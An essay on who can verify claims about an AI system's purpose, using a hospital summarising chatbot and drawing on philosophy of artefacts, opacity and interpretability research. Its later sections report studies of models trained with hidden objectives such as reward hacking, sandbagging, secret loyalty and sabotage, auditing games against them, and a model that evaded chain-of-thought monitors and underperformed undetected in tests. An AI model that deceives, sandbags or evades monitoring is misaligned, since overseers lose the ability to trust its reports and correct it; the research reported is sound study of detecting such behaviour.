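The word "largely" allows for bad workmanship. If clay flies off the potter's wheel and hits the walls, nobody has made a cup, but a roughly cup-shaped thing with a gap in it may still be a deformed cup. Thomasson counts the people responsible for production as makers, even if a machine does the shaping. She also limits their privilege to the nature of the kind. Many other properties of an artefact, such as its weight or whether it burns, depend on physical facts, whatever the maker believes.

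Some philosophers reject even this much. Hilary Kornblith replies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that when people no longer use a type of artefact for what its maker intended, the users' concept seems to be decisive. Verdejo (2014), in *Against Artifactual Epistemic Privilege*, imagines Caroline, who lives in a community without sofas. She invents one, leaves a note saying it is for sitting, and dies. In one version of the story, her neighbours follow the note. In the other, they decide after much debate that the object is a work of art or a religious artefact, put it in a museum and make copies, many of which would collapse under a person's weight. Verdejo concludes that in the second version Caroline never made a sofa, and so was badly wrong about what sort of thing she had created.

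That conclusion assumes that people's concepts depend partly on their social and physical surroundings, a widely held but disputable view. Even someone who accepts it might find it more natural to say that Caroline made a sofa and her neighbours then found another purpose for it. Either way, she still knew what she was trying to make, which is the knowledge relevant to a claim about the designers' aims.

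### The same argument about a trained model

Thomasson's first premise holds for the hospital's chatbot, because the company intended to make a general assistant and, by any ordinary standard, succeeded.

The second premise also holds. A potter's idea of a cup includes a hollow and a base, which the potter then shapes. But the designers' idea of an assistant is mostly about conduct, such as answering questions and refusing dangerous requests, and includes almost nothing about which computations should produce that conduct. So if the argument works, it rules out massive error by the designers only about the features in their idea.

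Most of the difficulty lies in the third premise. A potter can see whether a cup has a base, but a model's designers have to test whether training gave it the features they wanted, and outsiders with the same access could run the same tests. A largely successful assistant can also still surprise its designers, for example if it occasionally leaves an allergy out of a summary or talks about goblins. OpenAI's staff knew what they were trying to make, but they still had to investigate why their model talked about goblins.

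Designers might try to extend their authority by including more in their idea of what they are making. They might set out to make an assistant with no aim beyond helping, which would cover claim (d), that nothing in the chatbot works toward another aim. The argument then implies that if they have made a thing of that kind, their idea of it is largely right, but it doesn't establish whether they have made one. Thomasson recognises a similar gap when she discusses a story in which aliens secretly make our "pencils" as monitoring devices and fool people into thinking they made the pencils themselves, as writing tools. She argues that makers can't be massively wrong about the kind they create, but that nobody has infallible knowledge of being the maker of a particular thing.

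The older tradition doesn't help the developer much more. A company that can repeat a training run can, in one sense, build the model again. But people can bake sourdough for years without knowing what the yeast is doing, and under Floridi's formulation a maker must also know the relations that account for the result. The company has this kind of knowledge about its training procedure, but much less of it about the model the procedure produced.

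The designers therefore have special authority on claim (a), that they built the chatbot as a general assistant. Having made the model gives them hardly any authority on claim (c), that the chatbot rarely omits a drug allergy, or on claim (d). They can investigate both of those claims better than the nurse because they have access to the weights, the training data and the test results, and they could share that access.

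### Don't instrument makers have the same problem?

One could object that this asks too much of makers. Boge, in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, points out that even the manufacturers of measuring instruments typically know only up to a point how their products work in detail. Much of what they know comes from rules of thumb, measurement and practical experience. Instruments often combine components from different manufacturers, and the interactions between components add further uncertainty. This uncertainty can arise with only a few parts, so complexity isn't the whole explanation.

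Boge and Paul Grünke distinguish three degrees of opacity. A process is opaque if some of the elements relevant to knowing about it are unknown, *essentially* opaque to someone who cannot know them all, and *fundamentally* opaque if no one can. They argue that all three can occur without AI. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the environmental philosopher Steven Vogel goes further and holds that every builder relies on processes they neither designed nor understand. People still trust thermometers, and they seem to be right to do so.

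The comparison suggests that a developer who can't explain how a model works may still be able to vouch for some of what it does, since manufacturers vouch for instruments they only partly understand. But scientists don't simply take an instrument's reliability as given. In the high-energy physics case that Boge and Grünke studied, interpreting the results depended on uncertainties about the equipment, which researchers had to keep re-evaluating and reduce where they could. The comparison therefore supports relying on a developer's word where somebody has done similar work on the model, under conditions like those in which people will use it.

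Boge also insists that AI is different because people may not know what the system has learned to respond to, which he treats as a separate dimension of opacity. In one of his examples, physicists used a neural network to sort particle-collision data by whether the particles were new or already known. When they statistically erased information about certain quantities, such as the masses of intermediate products in the decay, the network failed. It had apparently learned, without being given them, the quantities that physicists use for the same job.

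Someone who makes a thermometer normally knows that it should respond to temperature, and can compare it with another thermometer. The physicists could run their test because they already had a good idea which quantities mattered. Listing what matters in discharge notes is much harder. A model might pick out allergies because it has learned that they matter to the patient's care, or because they usually appear under a certain heading. Its summaries would look the same either way until the hospital redesigned its forms.

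### Whether experience can replace the company's word

With many artefacts, the designer's word matters less over time. The owner of a five-year-old car now believes it will get her to work because it has done so for five years, not because somebody designed it to. People who use rafts have no reason to care that nobody knows who designed the first one. Houkes argues that successful use is evidence at least as strong as whatever considerations guided the designer, so it supplements the designer's testimony and eventually replaces it.

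Houkes limits this claim in two ways. First, experience replaces the designer's word about how well a plan works, but as long as people follow the plan, the designer's word still indirectly determines what they do and how they judge the results. Second, experience with a kind of thing may not carry over to each type on sale. People have used toothbrushes for generations, yet a hard brush made for adults may damage a baby's enamel, so a parent still depends on what the manufacturer says about a particular brush.

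Users can judge from experience whether a chatbot serves some of its purposes, as they can with the car. After a few months, a nurse can tell whether its summaries are readable and save her time. She can't learn about omitted allergies in the same way. John finds out whether his plan worked by touching his hair, but the nurse would have to compare the summary with the full record, and the hospital bought the chatbot partly so that she wouldn't have to read that record. If she never makes the comparison, a summary that left out an allergy will seem to her as successful as the others.

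Suppose that she does check every summary, and that the chatbot independently omits an allergy from one in every thousand on average. The probability that she finds no omissions in 500 summaries is 0.999^500, or about 61%, so she would more likely than not find none and conclude that the chatbot never makes this mistake. She would need to check about 3,000 summaries before the chance of finding none fell to 5%. Real failures are also unlikely to be independent. If they come mostly from long records, a nurse on a ward where patients stay for one night might never see any, however many summaries she checks.

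Users can pool their experience. Generations of raft users did this without trying, because everyone can see a raft sink. Twenty nurses with 500 summaries each would have 10,000 between them and, at the same rate, about ten omissions. But they would share what those omissions show only if they checked the records, recognised what was missing and told somebody who kept count. Otherwise each nurse would remember at most one or two odd cases, and probably none.

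Updates make a user's experience a weaker guide, because developers often replace their models, and a new model may appear behind the same text box and product name. The nurse is then like the driver with the catalytic converter, whose new car looked exactly like the old one. Part of her experience will still apply, since the new model very probably writes fluent summaries too. But her 500 checked summaries are evidence about the old model, and they support a conclusion about the new one only if the two handle long records in much the same way. She can't tell whether they do, and may not know that there has been an update. A hospital that can stay on one version can rely on its evidence for longer, but only until the company withdraws that version.

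Nurses can't settle claim (d) by finding good summaries, however many they check. Experience could replace the company's word about allergies if enough people checked enough records between updates. If nobody at a hospital checks them, a nurse who has used the chatbot every day for a year still relies on testimony about its omissions, and that testimony may be about a model the hospital no longer uses.

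## What each group can check for itself

A nurse with a free month and the full records could count the allergies missing from the summaries herself. But however long she had, she couldn't see how the model turns a record into a summary, and even the company's engineers can follow only part of that process. The nurse and the engineers might both call the chatbot a black box, but they lack different knowledge and would need different help.

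### Opacity to a person at a time

Philosophers call this condition *opacity*, and most start from Paul Humphreys's 2009 definition, from his work on computer simulations in science. As Greif reports in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know some "epistemically relevant" element of it at that time. The *essential* opacity that Boge and Grünke describe is also relative to a person, and for Humphreys it depends on what that person's nature allows them to know.

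Humphreys did not say what makes an element relevant. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, suggests that an element might be a step between input and output, and that it is relevant to a person who can cite it to explain another step or the final result. An engineer might cite an internal variable. A nurse couldn't use that, but she could use the fact that the model tends to miss information early in a long record.

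On this definition, opacity is always relative to a person or group, and it can change over time. The cause of the goblins was opaque to OpenAI's staff until they traced it to a reward signal. Hospital staff who have spent months learning when their chatbot fails may find it opaque again as soon as the company replaces the model.

The word "all" makes the definition very demanding, since hardly anyone knows every relevant step in how a lift works. It seems better to treat opacity as a matter of degree, as Claus Beisbart does in a paper that Greif discusses. What counts as impossible to know also depends on practical limits, which for Zednik are a person's time, money and computing power.

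Humphreys sometimes described opaque processes as too fast for people to follow. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects that speed isn't the problem. A trivial calculation also runs too fast to watch, but a programmer can review it afterwards. Reviewing every step of a long enough program, though, could take more than a lifetime. A post on the blog Crooked Timber (2026) defines a process as opaque when the person responsible can't survey its steps in time to decide. By that definition, a process is opaque to a nurse who must arrange care for tomorrow morning if an analysis of its steps won't arrive until next week.

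### Secrecy, skill and scale

In *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell traced opacity to three sources, which affect different people: secrecy, a lack of technical skill, and a mismatch between machine learning and human reasoning.

Secrecy affects nearly everyone outside the company, and disclosure would remove it. The company could publish a description of its training data, or show the data to an evaluator who promises not to pass it on, though everybody else would then have to take the evaluator's word. Secrecy also affects the company itself. A hospital can't freely hand over patients' records, so the company's designers may never see what their chatbot does with them.

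Patients, nurses and most hospital managers lack the technical skill to examine the model. If the company published the model's weights, the nurse would have a very large file of numbers she couldn't interpret. Years of study would help her, but a hospital would more sensibly hire an expert, and the nurse would then rely on that person's word.

The mismatch also affects that expert and the people who trained the model. Burrell, whom Creel quotes, locates it between "mathematical optimization in high-dimensionality" and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". Training adjusts an enormous number of quantities together to raise a score, and nothing in that process favors steps a person could follow. Disclosure and education don't change this; that would take a simpler model or better methods of analysis.

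*On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* describes how Prony organised human computers during the French Revolution to produce mathematical tables. Each computer needed to understand only her own step, while a master mathematician could, in principle, check the whole. Charles Babbage modelled his calculating engines on this arrangement. An AI company also divides the work, among people who gather data, write the training software and run the tests. But nobody there is in the mathematician's position, because nobody can follow the whole process by which the finished model turns a patient's record into a summary.

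### Why large networks defeat their own experts

In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) asks which property of these networks makes them opaque, and distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is *inference-opaque* if experts who have inspected it can't say why, in general, it gives the output it does for a given input. It is *training-opaque* if they can't say how, in general, its training data produced its parameters.

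He considers five possible causes of opacity: the size of the network, its use of continuous values, its nonlinearity (responses that aren't simply proportional to the input), its internal variables that have no set meaning, and its training on small batches of data in a particular order. He tests each one by adding it to a simple model that people find transparent and seeing whether the model becomes opaque. A decision tree, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, is nonlinear, yet people can easily follow a small one. Nobody could follow one with millions of nested questions, so size is enough for inference-opacity.

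A model is training-opaque if it was trained in batches and the result depends on their order. Even a network with two parameters would be training-opaque if trained this way, since thousands or millions of examples may have adjusted each parameter and nobody kept a record of the sequence. Size alone doesn't make a model training-opaque, because in some very large but simple models one can still calculate each parameter directly from the data.

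Real networks have most of these properties at once, and the combination might make a network inference-opaque even though no single property does. Against this, Søgaard reports that he found no small inference-opaque model in the literature, though he admits he can't prove that size is the only source of this opacity. If he is right, people can understand a large network only through a smaller substitute, which leaves things out. Researchers can sometimes remove 19 of every 20 parameters with little loss of performance, but a network that started with a million would still have 50,000.

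Søgaard compares this trade-off to summarising a text, where shorter summaries tend to be less faithful. Someone reading an evaluator's readable account of the chatbot therefore can't tell from the account alone what is missing, and the same is true of the chatbot's readable account of a patient.

He also asks what we are comparing networks with. In his example, a doctor called Mary has happened to see sleep apnoea only in patients with bushy eyebrows. When she diagnoses the next such patient, neither she nor anyone else may be able to say whether the eyebrows influenced her. A network's computations are at least explicit, and someone could in theory print them out. This seems a fair reply to anyone who trusts clinicians to write summaries but would reject the chatbot merely for being opaque. It helps less with claim (d), that nothing in the chatbot works toward another aim, because we have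 far less experience of what training produces than our long experience of what doctors tend to want.

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) argue in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* that it is wrong to call these networks black boxes, because people designed and built them, so we know their structure and what they are for. They are right about the general layout and the arithmetic, and nothing mysterious goes on inside. But a description of the arithmetic won't tell a hospital why the model overlooks an allergy list in a long record.

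Part of this disagreement is about the word "opacity", which Raleigh and Knoks (2025) set out to clarify in *Clarifying the Opacity of Neural Networks*. Beisbart (2026) says it could be an umbrella term for the various difficulties people have with machine learning, or it could name one specific problem that does much to explain them. The umbrella use is harmless as long as one says who doesn't know what.

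### The algorithm, the code and the run

Creel asks what skilled people with access to a system can still fail to know about it. She distinguishes three kinds of transparency.

*Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the program turns an input into an output. People can lack it even when they can read the code. In genetic programming, a computer repeatedly swaps and randomly changes parts of the most successful programs, and the final program may be so long and odd that nobody can tell what rule it follows. Climate models can have the same problem without any machine learning, because programmers keep adding local fixes that work but have no principled justification.

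*Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, implemented the same model with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB. When they compared the results, they found coding errors that neither they nor other cosmologists had known about, even though they knew what the software was supposed to calculate.

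*Run transparency* is knowledge of how a program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data it used. Cosmic rays can corrupt the data in a balloon-borne telescope, and reading the code would not reveal this. Creel's other example is software that uses a defendant's number of previous arrests to predict whether they will reoffend. If police arrest some groups more readily for the same crimes, the scores will be biased even though the code does what its programmers intended.

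Creel argues that someone can have one of these kinds of knowledge without having another. Engineers can trace every number through a small neural network and still not know what rule it has learned for classifying images. This distinction also helps with Guest and colleagues' argument, because builders mostly know about the training procedure.

At the hospital, an omitted allergy could come from any of the three places. The model may have learned a poor rule about what matters in a long record, the hospital's software may cut off records above a certain length before sending them, or a clerk may have attached the wrong file. If the software is cutting off the page with the allergy list, the company's researchers could study the model at length without finding the fault, but a hospital technician might find it in an afternoon by looking at what the software sends.

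### Who needs which explanation

Zednik takes the example of a bank that uses machine learning to estimate the risk of lending to an applicant, and sorts what different people need to know into four questions.

- *What* does the system take in and give out? A teller who enters the applicant's details has to know, for instance, that the year comes first in the date of birth.
- *Why* does it give that output? Zednik means which features of the world the numbers correspond to, and not what its makers had in mind. An employee who decides on loans has to know that an output of 0.794 indicates a fairly high risk. The applicant may want to know whether a low income counted against her, and a regulator whether the system treats a foreign place of birth as a sign of risk.
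- *How* does it get from input to output? Engineers who have to change the system's behaviour need to know which internal variables lead to the score.
- *Where* does the processing happen? This matters to engineers who maintain the hardware, and sometimes to applicants who care which country holds their data.

Zednik concludes that for several of these people, making a system transparent means looking at the world it deals with rather than inside the system. He illustrates this with a probably apocryphal story about a network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. The photographs showed all the friendly tanks on a sunny day and all the enemy tanks on a cloudy one, so the network learned to recognise the weather instead. Someone who remembered the weather on those two days could probably have guessed what was wrong.

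This account is persuasive about what people need to be told, but it doesn't settle whether they can tell that an explanation is true. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that her low income was the reason for its decision. If that is true, and she is entitled to believe it, the system has become less opaque to her, because Humphreys's definition concerns what she knows, not how she learned it. But she hasn't verified the explanation, because she has seen only one decision. She would need data on many other applicants to find out whether her place of birth made a difference. A regulator may be able to demand that data.

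The bank can look up how many of its borrowers with scores near 0.794 failed to repay, which whoever sold it the software might never learn.

### The four claims, group by group

The table applies these distinctions to the claims about the hospital's chatbot. Black-box evaluators can only send the model questions and read its answers. White-box evaluators can also examine its parameters and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. The table assumes neither kind of evaluator has the hospital's patient records.

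| | (a) The company built it as a general assistant | (b) In this hospital it is for summarising notes | (c) It rarely omits a drug allergy | (d) Nothing in it works toward another aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designers | Can verify: they took part in the decisions | Rely on the hospital's word: the hospital decided this | Partial evidence: they can run large tests, but seldom on this hospital's records | Partial evidence: they have full access, but their methods explain only part of the model |
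| Hospital | Partial evidence: it sees the product handle many tasks, but not the company's plans | Can verify: it made the decision | Can verify for the version in use, if staff compare enough summaries with records | Relies on the company's word: good summaries are compatible with several aims |
| Nurses | Partial evidence: they can try it on other tasks | Can verify: they have the hospital's instruction in front of them | Partial evidence: they can check single summaries, but too few to establish a rate | Rely on the company's word, passed on by the hospital: they see only summaries |
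| Black-box evaluators | Partial evidence: tests show what it can do, not what anyone intended | Rely on the hospital's word: the model's answers don't show what one hospital decided | Partial evidence: they can measure a rate on test records, which may differ from the hospital's | Partial evidence: they may catch signs of another aim, but can't rule one out |
| White-box evaluators | Partial evidence: the weights contain no record of anyone's plans | Rely on the hospital's word: the decision isn't in the weights either | Partial evidence: they may also learn why omissions happen, but still lack the hospital's records | Partial evidence: they can search inside for another aim, but can't examine everything |
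| Patients | Rely on the company's word: most never use the product | Rely on a nurse's word: they don't see the instruction | Rely on the hospital's word for the rate, but can check their own summary if they see it | Rely on the company's word, usually at third hand |

Nurses can verify (b) even though somebody told them. When the hospital tells its nurses to use the chatbot for summaries, the instruction is part of what makes the chatbot a tool for that purpose. A nurse who reads the instruction therefore has the evidence itself, while a patient who hears about it from the nurse has only a report.

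The designers' entry for (a) slightly overstates what they can check for themselves. It is accurate for the people who decided what to build, but many engineers on a large project know the overall plan only because a manager described it to them.

No group can verify all four claims. At least one group can verify each of (a), (b) and (c), so people who shared their evidence honestly could cover all three. Nobody can verify (d), even by pooling evidence, because no present method examines everything that happens inside a large model, and this limits the designers as well as the white-box evaluators. Experiments are needed to determine how much their methods can establish.

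The entries for (c) show that people with more access to the model aren't always better able to check a claim. A white-box evaluator knows far more about the weights than the hospital does, but may know nothing about how the hospital's doctors write notes or how long its records run. To check a claim about a particular ward, evaluators need access to the ward as well as the model.

The hospital can pick 300 discharges of patients with a recorded drug allergy, deliberately choosing long records, and compare each record with its summary. If omissions are independent, finding no missing allergies would be fairly good evidence that the true omission rate for such records is below 1%, since at a 1% rate there is only about a 5% chance of finding none. A simple text search could do the first pass, but staff would still have to read some summaries in full, because a search for "penicillin" would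 also accept "no allergy to penicillin".

The company could run a much larger test on records from elsewhere and would learn more than the hospital about very rare failures. But the results would apply to this hospital only if its records were similar, and the test would miss any fault in the hospital's own software. After its 300 comparisons, the hospital knows something about the chatbot that the designers don't, and they can use it to improve the model only if the hospital tells them.

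Preece and colleagues use the phrase "unknown knowns" for things that are outside an AI system's scope but that people elsewhere know. A ward has many of these. For example, the nurses might know that one department records allergies on a paper form, which someone later scans as an image the chatbot never receives. If nobody entered the patient's penicillin allergy, the summary will match the record, and every test that compares the two will count it as correct. The patient could spot the mistake at once if someone showed her the summary.

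## How far looking inside a model can confirm its purpose

The weights contain no trace of the hospital's decision to use the chatbot for summaries. But if training left the chatbot with some other aim, such as producing smooth summaries that raters like, something in the weights must account for it. *Interpretability* research explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. If it worked well enough, the designers could use it to verify claim (d), that nothing in the chatbot works toward another aim.

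### What the designers would have to show

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers try to reverse-engineer a network by splitting it into simpler parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing that hypothesis. To verify (d), the designers would have to find any features that could amount to another aim, intervene on them to show whether they affect the summaries, and have good grounds for thinking that they had missed nothing relevant.

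A single processing unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look instead for *features*, patterns of activity across many units that each correspond to one concept. A popular tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns a large dictionary of such patterns. It approximates each activation x as a weighted sum of dictionary entries d, x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, in which nearly all the weights a are zero. A researcher then reads the texts on which an entry is most active and gives it a label, such as "reassuring tone".

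Such labels can mislead. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study of BERT, an older language model, in which people gave the same direction in the model's activations very different meanings depending on which collection of texts the examples came from. A label is a hypothesis until someone tests it by intervening on the model. For example, researchers can run the prompt "the capital of France is", replace one internal value with the value from "the capital of Italy is", and see whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. If it does, that value helps determine which capital the model names. The test doesn't show how the model handles what the two prompts have in common, such as that the answer is a city.

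The designers could do something similar with the chatbot by suppressing the "reassuring tone" feature and checking whether the missing allergies reappear in the summaries. If the allergies reappeared, and suppressing other features made no difference, this would be good evidence that the feature contributes to the omissions.

An experiment like this can show that the chatbot has a particular unwanted tendency. To confirm claim (d), that it has no such tendencies, the designers would need something close to a full inventory, which no current dictionary provides. When researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries, its performance dropped to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the dictionary had evidently left out something that mattered. A larger dictionary leaves out less, but in the limit it has one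 entry for every example and explains nothing.

A dictionary's contents also depend on the texts its makers chose. Sharkey and colleagues report that dictionaries trained on general text mostly lacked a good entry for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries trained on chats had one. So a search for other aims could fail because of the choice of texts. An aim might also have no entry, because dictionaries list patterns of activity and an aim could consist in how many ordinary patterns affect one another.

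### Words a model is ready to say

A newer tool avoids the need to label features by hand. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal state into a ranked list of words. A language model processes text in a long series of layers. For each layer ℓ, the researchers measured how a small change in the internal state at one position in the text, t, changes the state in the final layer at that position and every later one, t′. They averaged this over a thousand prompts:

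J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Multiplying an internal state by this average, then applying the model's usual last step, gives the words that the state generally makes the model more likely to produce. Averaging separates what the model tends to produce from what it happens to produce on one prompt.

The researchers tried the lens on two models they had reason to distrust. In one, which had learned to appease the biases of the systems that score outputs during training, they found the words "reward" and "bias". In the other, which tended to write malicious code, they found "secretly" and "trick". During safety tests, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and when the researchers removed the corresponding patterns, new malicious behaviour could appear. When they removed the ten strongest lens patterns across many layers, accuracy on multi-step reasoning fell from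 almost perfect to almost zero, while performance on simple classification hardly changed. The words therefore seem to reflect something the model uses in reasoning.

Gurnee and colleagues call the lens approximate and incomplete. It covers only concepts that fit into a single token (a word or part of one). The lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and the researchers can't be sure whether those layers contain nothing that can be put into words or the lens misses it. The patterns it finds explain at most 10% of the variation in a model's activity beyond what random patterns would explain. Most of the rest appears to be grammar and bookkeeping rather than hidden reasoning. But a preference for smooth summaries might work at that level, as a habit of style that never shows up as a word. The researchers also knew what both models had learned to do, so they could tell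 which words were significant.

### Searching without knowing the answer

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, proposed testing auditors with an *auditing game*, in which one group trains a model with a known fault and auditors who don't know what the fault is try to find it. Their model had a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores from the training process in ways that its designers did not want. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams that investigated found the objective.

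Auditors can sometimes find an aim that a model has learned to hide, but it is much less clear how often. Three of the four teams succeeded. Even if all four had been equally skilled and equipped, that result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The teams can't repeat the exercise to narrow this range, because they now know the answer.

AI agents can play this game repeatedly because each run starts afresh. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that investigated the same model by chatting with it, searching its training data and using interpretability tools. The agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings. Interpretability tools and the ability to search the training data by meaning were key to finding the goal, which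 is the best evidence from this game that access matters. A hospital that can only chat with its chatbot has neither of these. However, Anthropic's researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so the success rates may be too high.

Both results concern one model and one objective, which the researchers had planted. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore made 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and trained them not to confess. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. In each run it submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

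With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0% by having a second AI write many varied openings and letting the agent read how the model continued them. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had only the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training against confessing, white-box tools made the agent slightly worse. In the hardest group, which had also learned from examples of the behaviour, no tool added more than 2.1 percentage points.

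The agent often failed to use what the tools gave it, so this is weaker evidence against interpretability than it looks after Anthropic's result. One model had learned to cheat on programming tests by writing the expected answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder picked out features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A better investigator might have followed the clue. The tools also didn't search the training data, although doing so had been very useful in the earlier game.

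Some evidence also supports the other side. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Sheshadri and colleagues note that black-box access was not enough to identify the models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. The game had only ten models and one team of auditors. Several white-box methods looked promising, but the researchers tried them only after learning which models were sandbagging, so they did not test the methods blind.

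*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports an audit closer to the hospital's situation, of clinical models with a planted bias about race, gender or age. An auditing agent without access to the models' internals succeeded much more often with models that tended to state their bias (a correlation of 0.79). A chatbot that preferred short summaries without saying so would presumably be one of the harder cases.

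### What it is worth to find nothing

These success rates give a rough idea of how much a clean audit should reassure the designers. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that the chatbot has another aim, and their audit would find such an aim 58% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the probability that the chatbot has another aim falls to 0.1 × 0.42 / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9), or about 4.5%. If the audit would find such an aim only 22.2% of the time, the average across tools for the hardest AuditBench models, the probability falls to about 8%. The audit is worth doing in both cases, but it falls well short of establishing (d).

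The calculation is probably too optimistic. The AuditBench agent was told that there was something to find and had ten guesses. The designers of a real chatbot don't know whether there is anything to find, and nobody can tell them afterwards whether they missed it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) presents another auditing method but doesn't establish how often it misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm. Auditors also need examples of an unwanted behaviour before they can use the method to look for it, so it is little help in finding an aim that nobody has thought of.

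Planted behaviours may also be easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the narrow training used to plant them changes a small, interpretable part of a model, whereas an aim that developed gradually in ordinary training might be more spread out.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour that nobody had planted. They ran models on large numbers of prompts, mostly from real users, looked for odd answers, and edited the prompts to find out what caused them. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 wrongly described the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had evidently caused the mistake.

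The researchers then asked an AI predictor whether various edits would change a model's behaviour. Some predictors saw only the conversation, and others could also use one of three tools that read activations. All three tools had helped in earlier auditing games, but none improved the predictions here. The researchers checked one tool's output for explicit links between cause and effect, and found them for 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour, although the three tools' outputs usually mentioned both the thing edited and the behaviour. The tools only read activations, so the result doesn't count against interventions on a model's internals, such as replacing the value for France with the value for Italy.

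The hospital could run the same kind of experiment on its chatbot without access to the weights. Staff could move the allergy list to the end of a long record, generate 30 summaries of each version, and count the omissions. They would learn whether the position of the list matters, but very little about (d).

### The model's own explanation

It would be much easier to ask the chatbot why it left something out. According to *Pando* (2026), a test of interpretability methods, asking works at least as well as any white-box method when a model's explanations are faithful to how it decides. But explanations aren't always faithful, as Claude's mistaken account of how it added 36 and 59 showed.

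Many models also write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers monitor these for signs of misbehaviour. Sharkey and colleagues cite several studies showing that chains of thought don't entirely match how models reach their decisions. Karvonen and colleagues found mismatches in response to ordinary prompts as well.

Still, a chain of thought should be better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, at least for hard problems. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens patterns from Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lost much less of its accuracy on maths problems if it could write out the steps than if it had to answer at once. Apparently the model used the written steps for some of the reasoning it would otherwise have done internally. If a model needs the text to solve a problem, the text must contain at least part of the solution.

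Developers may not be able to rely on reading a model's chain of thought for long. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, states that the model's *monitorability* is lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card (a developer's published report on a model's abilities, tests and risks), as quoted in the forum post *Astra is hard to monitor*, uses this term for how far a chain of thought contains incriminating information about misbehaviour. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought. When testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could do badly on purpose without detection, and it sometimes got past the monitors in sabotage tasks.

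OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. The statement therefore does not show that Astra hides things in normal use, but it does weaken the evidence that a model is hiding nothing when its chain of thought shows no sign of misconduct. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts fear other companies will copy and extend a design used in Astra until nobody can read the models' reasoning steps at all.

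The usefulness of a chain of thought depends on what it contains. If the chatbot wrote that it was dropping the allergy to keep the summary short, the designers would have a specific suspicion they could test by allowing longer summaries. If it wrote nothing suspicious, they still couldn't tell whether the model had another aim or just a habit of style, since the chain of thought might not mention either. OpenAI itself concludes that developers need auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

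### Who runs the tools and who reads the results

If interpretability eventually worked well enough, people might no longer have to take a developer's word about what is inside a model, because anyone could check with a public tool. There has been some progress. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models and their auditing agent, and lens readings for several open models are available online, so a skilled outsider can repeat the work and disagree with it.

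One could reply that this only moves the dependence to whoever runs and reads the tools. Outsiders can't examine the activations of a company's closed model unless the company lets them. Even people with complete access make many choices that a reader of their report can't check. For example, Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the raw output of some white-box tools in several stages before their agent could use it. Some newer tools are AI models that describe activations in plain English, so anyone who relies on the descriptions also relies on the people who trained and tested the tool.

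An audit at Anthropic shows that the result can depend heavily on who reads the evidence. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, prepared five versions of Claude and trained three of them to sabotage the company's work. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations with the models and summarised what it found. A researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to classify them, and got all five right. But the automated summaries and scores had exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual conversations contained clear evidence against the other two, but they were lost among thousands of others until the researcher read those with the most worrying scores.

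Anyone who had read only the summaries would probably have cleared two sabotaging models, even though these models had not been trained to hide what they did. The researcher also missed some evidence. Given the words "The next time I'm deployed", one model continued with a plan to insert "vulnerabilities and backdoors". This audit examined behaviour, not activations, but people who read features or word lists also have to pick out the few that matter.

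For now, the evidence favours the view that interpretability changes what people must take on trust about a system's purpose. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural tests handle badly. They also list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of using these methods for safety.

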